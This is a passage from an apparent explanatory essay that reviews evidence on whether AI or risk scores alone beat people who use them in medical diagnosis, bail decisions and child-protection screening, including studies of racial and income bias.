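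Citations may lead physicians to accept wrong answers. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and the cause could run the other way, because physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the citation more generously. Citations were still useful overall, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when they supported its answer and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

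Physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, but rejected its correct advice 61 times when they were wrong themselves. Most of the lost accuracy came from ignoring the AI, which fits the essay's argument better than the usual worry about overreliance.

CORA's score on this test may be inflated, however, because the questions came from published collections that Llama 4 could have seen in training. On newer cases, where it had to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list, the same system was right only 62.2% of the time. A version built on GPT-5 was right 80.5% of the time. Physicians did not take this harder test, so it doesn't show whether either version would have outperformed them.

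### What the reviews add

Reviews of this research are less decisive than the individual studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies published up to June 2025 and found only ten that qualified. Two measured diagnostic accuracy. Their combined results were consistent with AI assistance making doctors anywhere from less than a tenth as accurate to 33 times as accurate, a range too wide to be useful to a hospital. In two other studies, which scored diagnosis and treatment together, AI raised doctors' scores by about five points. In studies that also tested AI alone, doctors using AI did not always do better than AI alone.

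A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which the JAMA essay cites, concluded that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. Medical Economics presents this as similar to Vaccaro and colleagues' result, but it is weaker because the teams may have done just as well as AI alone. If so, a doctor's review takes time and money but doesn't harm patients, and a hospital might keep it for other reasons.

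Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 helped doctors make better decisions about patient care but slowed them down. Doctors with GPT-4 still did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

### Getting the facts from a patient

In most of these studies, someone had already organized the patient's information into a written case. The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it receives a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. Wachter points to an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when ordinary people described the case to it than when it received the written version.

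*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that participants in the Oxford study were describing someone else's symptoms. One participant read that a patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI about a "bad headache", a mistake that a real patient would be less likely to make. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite AMIE's better results at taking histories, but this is limited evidence because AMIE's patients were actors.

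The best evidence that AI alone now does better comes from 461 real visits to an online urgent care clinic. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied a system that questioned patients by chat and then recommended a diagnosis, tests and treatment. A doctor who could see these recommendations then treated the patient. Other doctors reviewed the records and rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions as optimal in 67.1%. They rated the AI's advice better in 20.8% of visits, the doctor's better in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest.

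Emanuel and Baker-Butler treat this result as AI alone beating doctors who use AI. But Zeltzer and colleagues don't know whether the doctors looked at the AI's recommendations, so for some visits the study may be comparing AI with doctors working alone. The reviewers also knew which decisions came from the AI. According to Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?*, K Health, the company that operated the clinic with the Cedars-Sinai hospital group, funded the study.

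The study also covered only visits where the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the AI wasn't confident enough in 21% of cases, even though the complaints were simple ones such as coughs and urinary infections. The result therefore supports letting AI decide the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to a doctor, more than it supports removing doctors.

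The doctors' one clear strength was adapting to what patients told them during the consultation. This information was private, like the roofer's hospital contract, because the patient mentioned it after the AI had finished its questions. An AI that stayed in the conversation might get it too. Wachter expects AI to learn eventually to pick out what matters in a messy real case, so the two sides disagree here mainly about when AI will be able to do this.

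### Better decisions, but are patients healthier?

Sumant Ranji, a physician who also worked on the NOHARM study, makes a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that hospitals have spent decades improving things they can measure, such as how often doctors follow a guideline, and have learned that these improvements do not always help patients. Most studies in AI's favor measure the same kind of thing.

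The main example is an AI tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) looked at 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), published in Nature Medicine, reports a later randomized trial of patient outcomes. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who are not doctors but provide much of Kenya's primary care.

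Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit or rule out a useful one. Failures were rare, and many people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, so the effect of even much better decisions would be hard to detect in two weeks. The investigators think any benefit is probably modest.

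Ranji is right that this should make people wary of claims based on test scores. But the trial compared clinicians with and without AI and did not test AI deciding alone, so the result is as disappointing for human-AI teams as for AI. An advocate of AI alone could reply that the clinicians were free to ignore the warnings and may have ignored good ones, though the trial cannot show whether patients would have done better if clinicians had followed every warning.

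Ranji wants trials in real clinics that compare AI alone with the alternatives and measure patients' health. Few such trials exist, partly because rules on liability, licensing and payment are based on a clinician being in charge. For now, the evidence for AI alone is stronger on written cases than on whether patients live longer or feel better.

### Is a better diagnosis better medicine?

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors. The American College of Physicians also says that AI should not replace doctors' decisions. When Axios asked the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, about the JAMA essay, he questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine. An AMA framework published that month lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology as doctors' lasting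 duties. The AMA represents physicians, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and doctors objected (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). Even if Kennedy were right, a well-informed second opinion would not settle who should make the decision.

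Two doctors, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but they still want clinicians to be accountable for treatment. They argue that someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the result, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Rodman has worked on both the NOHARM and Everett studies, so he holds this view knowing the evidence for AI.

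Their argument combines two objections. The first, about owning the result, concerns responsibility, so no accuracy score could answer it. The second, about weighing a patient's circumstances, does concern accuracy, because those circumstances affect which decision is right. Suppose the recommended drug often causes a slight tremor, and the patient is a violinist who would rather live with the symptoms. A doctor who respected that choice would lose marks on a test that rewards following guidelines. Such tests can therefore understate what doctors contribute. But an AI can also ask patients about their work, which a hurried doctor may not do.

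### Does medical AI treat patients equally?

The trials so far provide little evidence about fairness. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors worked through at most six patients, far too few to compare error rates between ethnic groups. That comparison might require thousands of patients from each group.

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the description of the patient. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with different labels for race, income, housing, sexuality and gender identity but the same medical facts. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labeled as high-income. Current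 models may behave differently, but these results show that a model with extensive medical knowledge can still give different advice depending on a patient's income.

In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues changed details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, for example by adding to a patient's medical history. Every model they tested did worse, though specialized clinical tools that look up medical sources were less affected than general chatbots. The study tested reliability rather than bias against a group, but a model swayed by irrelevant details may also be swayed by a patient's race.

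A doctor would make the results fairer only by noticing and rejecting biased advice. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors also corrected very little of the software's bias.

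Doctors' accuracy can also differ between patient groups. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance*, Goh and colleagues (2025) showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. With GPT-4's advice, doctors' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so the gap between them hardly changed. Only about 25 doctors watched each video, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

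One practical advantage of AI deciding alone is that a developer can run the same case through a model thousands of times with different names and incomes, find differences in its advice, and try to remove them before the model is used on patients. Nobody can test a doctor that thoroughly, or be sure that correcting a doctor's bias will last. But patients benefit only if the developer does this testing and the correction doesn't make the model's advice worse.

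Fairness also depends on who gets which kind of care. In a book that the JAMA essay disputes, Wachter predicts that doctors using AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Poorer patients would get worse care if he is right, but if Emanuel and colleagues are right, people who pay extra for a doctor's review would be buying worse decisions. For someone who cannot see a specialist, the relevant comparison may be between AI and no advice, and every AI system was safer than doing nothing in the NOHARM cases.

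None of these experiments tests whether AI alone treats different groups of patients more equally than doctors using AI do. A new experiment could test this fairly cheaply by giving both the same written cases, changing only the patient's race, sex or income, and checking whose advice changes more.

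## Do judges improve on a risk score when they overrule it?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, demand money as bail, or order detention. Defendants who can't pay their bail usually stay in jail. By law, judges must impose only the restrictions needed to bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe.

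This narrow goal makes bail a good test of the claim, because researchers can count missed court dates and new arrests. A pretrial risk score predicts both. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that more than 40 American counties use one called the Public Safety Assessment. It adds up points for nine facts, mostly about the defendant's criminal record, and its designers set the points by analyzing 750,000 past cases. A local formula then turns the score into a recommendation, which the judge may override.

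Risk scores are far cruder than the AI systems that doctors have tested, because they can't process the text of a police report or generate questions. Judges who can't improve on these scores are unlikely to improve on a future AI that uses the whole case file.

### A simulation in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case that an algorithm could choose better than judges. They trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it decide whom to release. In the main simulation, "crime" meant missing a court date, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. If the algorithm had jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with the same level of crime. They also found that similar gains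 were possible while reducing racial disparities.

Nobody knows how the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released, so for the simulation the researchers inferred it from released defendants with similar records. They also assumed that the court would follow the algorithm in every case. Judges may have been aiming at something else, such as preventing violence, but the researchers found that violent crime would have fallen too.

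Other evidence also suggests that algorithms predict reoffending better than people do. An earlier experiment had found that members of the public did as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated that experiment and got the same result, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other sets of cases. The difference was especially large when participants did not get feedback after each answer, which is closer to how judges work.

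These studies compare algorithms with people working alone, so they don't show what happens when judges see an algorithm's advice and overrule it.

### Sixty-two judges and one score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied those overrides using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest risk score, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

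A judge may override a score because it seems wrong about the defendant, or because the judge is willing to take more or less risk than the score's designers were. To separate these reasons, the study compares each judge with the score at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. The researchers estimate how many would have done so if the court had released the 80 people with the lowest scores. If the estimate is 11, the judge's overrides did harm. A judge who was more lenient than the designers but ranked defendants in the same order as the score would have released the 80 with the lowest scores.

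The judge will have jailed some of the 80 people with the lowest scores, so the researchers also have to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. The court assigns judges by shift, so judges on the same shifts see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who offended, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This suggested that 14.7% of all defendants would offend if the court released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each cut-off on the score.

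Compared with following the score and releasing the same share of defendants, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who offended by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The study's averages show how a judge can do worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those offended, or about 13 of every 100 defendants. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have offended, or about 15 of every 100. The 17 people they jailed would therefore have added only one or two offenders, a rate of roughly 9%. On these figures, the people jailed were less risky than those released. The 9% is very rough, because a small change in the 14.7% estimate would change it a lot.

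The result does depend on extending the line. If the researchers had assumed nothing about the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption most favorable to the judges about everyone else, the share was still at least 87%. It also stayed near 90% when they weighted each offense by its cost to society, so the judges weren't simply accepting minor offenses to prevent serious ones.

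Angelova and colleagues also built a more sophisticated score from the same information, using a method like the one in the New York simulation. It lowered the share of offenders by another 0.4 percentage points. About 5% of judges beat this score, and 10% beat the original. Both percentages are uncertain by more than ten points, so the true share of judges who beat either score could be close to zero or around a fifth.

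### The judges who beat the score

The study's "high-skill" group consists of judges with a reasonable chance of beating the score. In this group, the share of released defendants who offended was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the score, while among the other judges it was 3.5 points higher. Luck doesn't explain all of this, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

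The high-skill judges were usually fairer as well, as measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend. Only about a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the score, but those who beat the score on accuracy were more likely to have a smaller gap too. For most judges in the study, then, AI alone would have been more accurate, with a racial gap no larger than theirs. But the best judges are evidence against the full claim, which requires AI alone to beat the best available team.

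High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the score about equally often and in similar cases. They also gave similar weight to the facts the score used, so the difference in skill probably comes from how they used other information. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone, although neither fact predicted much. In a survey of 28 judges, the low-skill group gave more weight to race, and the high-skill group gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

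Low-skill judges also overreacted to news that police had arrested a defendant for a serious violent crime while that person was free awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Such an arrest would not change the scores that a fixed formula gives unrelated defendants.

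The source of the high-skill judges' advantage is less clear. In this city, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to hear anything like the roofer's hospital contract. The report included details that the score ignored, such as signs of mental illness, and a future AI could read those. But when the researchers predicted the judges' decisions from the details they could code from the reports, the predictions reproduced almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage.

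Some of the lead may have come from helping defendants instead of predicting what they would do. High-skill judges were 9 percentage points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions kept people out of trouble, software that can only choose between release and detention could not provide that benefit. Its designers could have it choose conditions too, but they would first need evidence about which conditions work.

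A court could let only its best judges override the score, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to pick them reliably. The gain might also be small. If these judges heard a tenth of the cases and kept their 1.5-point lead, the whole court would improve by 0.15 points, less than the 0.4 points it would gain from a better algorithm. The court could do both, or send its best judges more cases.

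### One judge in Dane County

In a randomized trial of cash bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge made about as many mistakes with the score's advice as without it, a result that favors the judge. The advice did have some influence, since the judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge couldn't see them and in 24% when the judge could.

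The recommendations alone would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judge made about who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime, mainly because more people who would not have offended would have had to pay cash bail. The language model Llama 3 also did worse than the judge.

Llama 3 dates from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. Before letting a newer model decide, a court would also need to know whether the model gives the same answer every time for the same file, and whether the answer changes if only the defendant's race is changed.

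### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in several ways and seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether a score alone does better than a judge who can overrule it.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Stricter option | Detention | Cash bail |
| How often the score recommended it | 16% | 36% |
| How often judges chose it | 17% | 25% |
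| Cut-off used in the comparison | One that matched each judge's release rate | The score's own |

The most important difference is probably how strict the score was. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail much more often than the judge demanded it. A strict cut-off can make a score look bad even when it ranks defendants well. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would offend if released without cash bail.

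| Who decides | People given cash bail | Correctly | Wrongly | Offenders missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 80 | 170 | 120 | 290 |
| Score, as strict as the judge | 250 | 90 | 160 | 110 | 270 |
| Score, with a stricter cut-off | 360 | 115 | 245 | 85 | 330 |

The same score makes fewer mistakes than the judge in the second row and more in the third. Moving the cut-off gives cash bail to another 110 people, of whom 25 would have offended and 85 would not, a net increase of 60 mistakes. Both studies could be right, because Angelova and colleagues asked whether the score ranks defendants better than judges do, while Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether a court should adopt the recommendations as they stood.

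The third row looks bad partly because both kinds of mistake count equally. By that standard, the best policy in the example is to demand cash bail from nobody, which leads to only 200 mistakes. If missing an offender is three times as bad as demanding cash bail unnecessarily, the judge's weighted total is 530 and the strict score's is 500, so the strict score does better. Whether the Dane County score was too strict therefore depends partly on how a court weighs crime against unnecessary bail.

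The figures from both places support this explanation. In Dane County, the score's extra mistakes were mostly unnecessary demands for cash bail, as expected from a strict cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, the score was about as strict as the judges, and it did better even at its own cut-off. Following it would have meant releasing 84.5 of every 100 defendants, of whom about 12 would have offended. The judges released 83, of whom about 13 offended.

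The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good. In the mid-Atlantic city, about one judge in ten beat the score, and the Dane County trial had only one judge, so it can't show whether others there would have done as well. The scores differed too. The mid-Atlantic city had built and tested its score on its own defendants, while Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, which many counties share. Dane County's score could have been less accurate as a result, but neither study tested this.

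The comparison at the same release rate is more useful for assessing the claim about future AI, because a court that let software decide would still choose the cut-off and could pick one as lenient as its judges. The Dane County trial is a good reason not to automate that county's recommendations, but it is weaker evidence that judges rank defendants better than a score does.

### When judges follow the same advice unevenly

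In Kentucky, judges followed a risk score's advice more often for some defendants than for others. In 2011, the state recommended releasing people with low or moderate scores without money bail. If judges had always followed that recommendation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

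The recommendations still changed how judges set bail. Albright estimates that a recommendation raised lenient decisions for borderline defendants by 30% to 40%, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. The increase was 50% in earlier estimates. One explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges rarely face blame for jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody sees that mistake.

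This protection seems to have helped white defendants more. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates before the change. The recommendations then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 percentage points for Black defendants.

If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. AI alone would therefore have been fairer than the judges who used it, if fairness means equal rates of lenient bail.

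Most of the widening arose because judges whose defendants were mostly white followed the recommendations more than judges who saw many Black defendants, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the recommendations, the racial difference shrank by about three quarters. A court that checked each judge separately for bias could therefore miss most of the problem.

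These results cover only bail decisions, and they don't show whether the judges who rejected the advice were right about the risk. The racial findings are best treated as provisional, because the 2025 version's abstract and outline leave them out.

People may also apply the same score differently to rich and poor defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read descriptions of imaginary defendants, some of which included an estimate of the risk of reoffending. With the estimate, the chance of a jail or prison sentence fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. If judges do the same in real cases, giving them a risk score and leaving the decision to them could create a new disadvantage for poor people. Software that applied one cut-off to everyone would avoid this problem,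 but its decisions would still reflect any bias in the score.

### An experiment with explanations of bias

People might use advice more fairly if they could see how it was biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Peter Daish and colleagues concluded from the parole experiment that showing people a chart of the AI's bias makes their use of its advice fairer.

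The 48 participants were members of the public, not judges or parole officers. Each made eight decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with advice and a chart. The cases came from COMPAS records, which the researchers altered so that reoffending was equally common among men and women and among Black and white candidates. The artificial advice was right exactly half the time for every group, and the charts showed random numbers. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions.

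The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. The average gap shrank from 27 points to 11. But with few decisions, luck alone produces large gaps. The last column of the table shows the average gap expected from a participant who ignores race and has a 60% chance of being right on each case.

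| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| Advice | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Advice and chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Chance alone could therefore account for the whole improvement. The researchers say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of questions, but the close match in the table is a reason to doubt that. A fairer test would give participants better advice and the same number of decisions in every condition. Advice that is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss, so it can't show how people would treat a good score.

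## In child protection, do people with an algorithm beat the algorithm alone?

Most bail judges did worse than a risk score when they overruled it. The best field evidence that people with a score can do better than the score alone comes from child protection, where researchers have tested similar scores in the offices that handle reports of abuse and neglect.

American child protection agencies receive about four million reports a year. For each one, staff have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and they can't visit every family. If they wrongly dismiss a report, a child may be hurt again or killed. An investigation can traumatize a family that has done nothing wrong, and Black families are investigated more often than white ones.

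### Risk and benefit

Some agencies give their staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. The score uses removal to foster care as a proxy for serious maltreatment. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a Colorado county where a score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, 15 meant 14% and 20 meant 48%.

Even with a perfect forecast of harm, the agency would not know where a visit would do the most good. Suppose it can investigate only one of two cases. The first child's family has a long record, and a social worker already visits every week. The second child's family has no record, but the mother's new partner has started hitting the child.

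| | Risk of serious harm without an investigation | Risk with an investigation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Second child | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

The first child has the higher risk, but the investigator should visit the second. This may be common, since the agency in the Colorado county had already investigated, during the previous year, 30% of the children with the highest score.

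### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in that county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. A team of about five social workers discussed each report, for 20 minutes on average, and had to reach a unanimous decision. For randomly chosen households, the team could also look up the children's scores. Teams could ignore the scores, but they wrote them down in at least 73% of cases where scores were available.

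The researchers then used hospital records from the whole state to see which children came to harm. They combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Change when teams had the score | p-value | Planned before the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury | −21% | 0.068 | Yes |
| Index of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 | Only the six parts |
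| Number of separate visits of these kinds | −13% | 0.100 | No |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | −60% | 0.004 | No |

The fall in injuries is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The result for the index is barely significant, and the researchers decided how to combine the index's parts after registering their plan. All the estimates suggest less harm, so the score probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

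Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not the score was available, and having it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. It does seem to have helped them choose better among children with similar scores. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often when they had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new report.

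This is augmentation, but not yet evidence of synergy.

### Would the score alone have done better?

As is usual, the law did not allow a trial group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in one. In their main calculation, the agency investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. The table shows roughly how the results per 1,000 children would compare with those of teams that had no score. The comparison assumes that those teams investigated 30% of children at each score level, which is close to what they did.

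| | Score alone would investigate | Score alone would not |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 90 | 210 |
| Team did not | 210 | 490 |

The outcomes are known for the 580 children on whom the team and the score agree. For the 210 whom only the team investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, an assumption that favors the score. For the 210 whom only the score would have selected, they tried a range of values for how much a visit would have helped.

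Even with that generous assumption, children did better with teams that had the score than they would have with the score alone, unless a visit reduced harm by more than one standard deviation, in which case they would have done about equally well either way. A reduction of one standard deviation would be very large, about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not.

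However, the difference between the team and the score alone was not statistically significant, so the claim in the paper's abstract that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation in efficiency is stronger than this estimate can support. The generous assumption does strengthen the case for the team, because some of the 210 children who lost their visit would probably have been worse off.

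Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have relied on the score a little more, for example by investigating every child who scored 20. When teams didn't have the score, the children with a 20 whom they left uninvestigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had the score, this fell to 0.1, so mandatory investigations could have prevented much less harm. This improvement wasn't quite statistically significant either (p = 0.070).

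### Who was investigated in Colorado

The clearest racial difference was among children with below-average scores. Without the score, teams investigated about 69% of the Black children in this group and 27% of the others. With it, they investigated about 32% of the Black children and 30% of the others. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the Black children came to more harm as a result, but the trial was too small to rule that out.

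The trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. In the preregistered version of the analysis, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant. Gaps in harm also shrank between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families, but none of these changes was significant.

Deciding by the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without the score. Investigation rates were more equal across race, ethnicity, sex and income when teams used the score than they would have been with the score alone, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

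More investigations of poor children aren't necessarily unfair, because these children may have needed more visits. In the group without the score, children whose families received food stamps later suffered more harm than other children. Grimon and Mills reply that, in their simulation, the extra visits did not reduce harm to poor or Hispanic children more than the teams did. This is a reason to doubt that the extra visits were useful, but the result depends on the same assumed benefits as the main calculation.

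### Two comparisons in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar score since August 2016. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They later revised the figures in an *Extended Analysis* (2022), and one of the researchers reports the new figures in a GroupLens blog post with the original paper's title.

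| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Workers with the score | 50% | 43% | 7 points |

Workers said the score was often too high for families with many government records, such as past reports, arrests or public medical care. Black families tend to have more of these records. Most workers said they were considering what the records meant, not trying to narrow the racial gap. One thought a prison term that had ended ten years earlier was irrelevant.

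Using the score alone would also have meant investigating more children of both races, so part of the difference may come from a stricter cut-off, as in the Dane County bail trial. Cheng and colleagues tested different cut-offs in their original analysis and found that workers had a smaller racial gap at every one.

The score alone was 4.5% more accurate than the workers in the original analysis but 2% less accurate in the new one, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. In both analyses, accuracy differed more between Black and white children with the score alone than with the workers.

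Workers' decisions can also distort these accuracy figures. Suppose the score flags a child, but workers don't investigate. The child is then less likely to go into foster care, because nobody visited the home. The study may count the flag as a mistake even if a visit would have uncovered abuse.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) instead compares the county's decisions on 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, before and after the county introduced the score. Before the score, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The score reduced that gap by 3.3 points.

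The gap shrank most, by 6 points, among reports with scores of 18 to 20. The county investigates most of these automatically unless a supervisor objects. Limiting workers' discretion therefore seems to have made decisions more equal in this group, which is some evidence for letting AI decide alone.

Both results can be true, because workers with the score had a smaller gap than workers without it, and a smaller gap than the score alone would have produced. The studies also focus on different kinds of equality. Before the county introduced the score, reports about Black children were 6.4 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than similar reports about white children with the same score. A single cut-off would remove that gap, because everyone with the same score would get the same decision. It would still produce a large overall gap, because more Black children have high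 scores.

Which of these matters more depends partly on whether a score of 18 means the same danger for a Black child as for a white child. It may not, because the score predicts removal, and officials may remove Black and white children at different rates when the danger is the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children who faced the same risk of future maltreatment at home. If the same is true in Pittsburgh, a score that predicted removals more accurately would also reproduce this bias more closely.

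### Did equality come at the children's expense?

An agency could narrow the racial gap by ignoring Black children who are in danger. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted how often workers dismissed a report and the child entered foster care within six months. This fell from about 15 to 12 in every 1,000 reports about white children, and from 30 to 27 in every 1,000 about Black children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care also became slightly less common for both groups, although they rose among the highest-risk reports.

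This suggests that the narrower gap did not come from missing more abuse. But the study compares two periods, so other changes in the county could have contributed, and the overall racial gap widened again in later years. Two of the three researchers also helped build the tool. They dismiss the comparison by Cheng and colleagues as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to decide by the score alone. They describe the county's use of the score fairly, but any study of AI alone there has to be theoretical for the same reason.

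A software fault provides more direct evidence about overrides. For more than a year after launch, the tool showed workers some incorrect scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, which found that workers were less likely to follow the score when the fault had made it wrong. If the software had decided alone, it would have acted on every incorrect score.

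This is evidence against the premise that people can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, but it doesn't refute it, because workers may also have overridden many correct scores. The fault was also an unusual kind of mistake, because workers could see the family's records and may have noticed that a score didn't match them. They would have no such clue when a correctly calculated score turns out to be wrong about a child's future. The fault affected only a small share of reports, and most of the incorrect scores were close to the right ones.

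### Following the score in Northampton County

In a third county, Northampton, people seem to have done better by acting on the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomized trial there with 4,752 reports. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for some cases they received a risk score along with the usual records.

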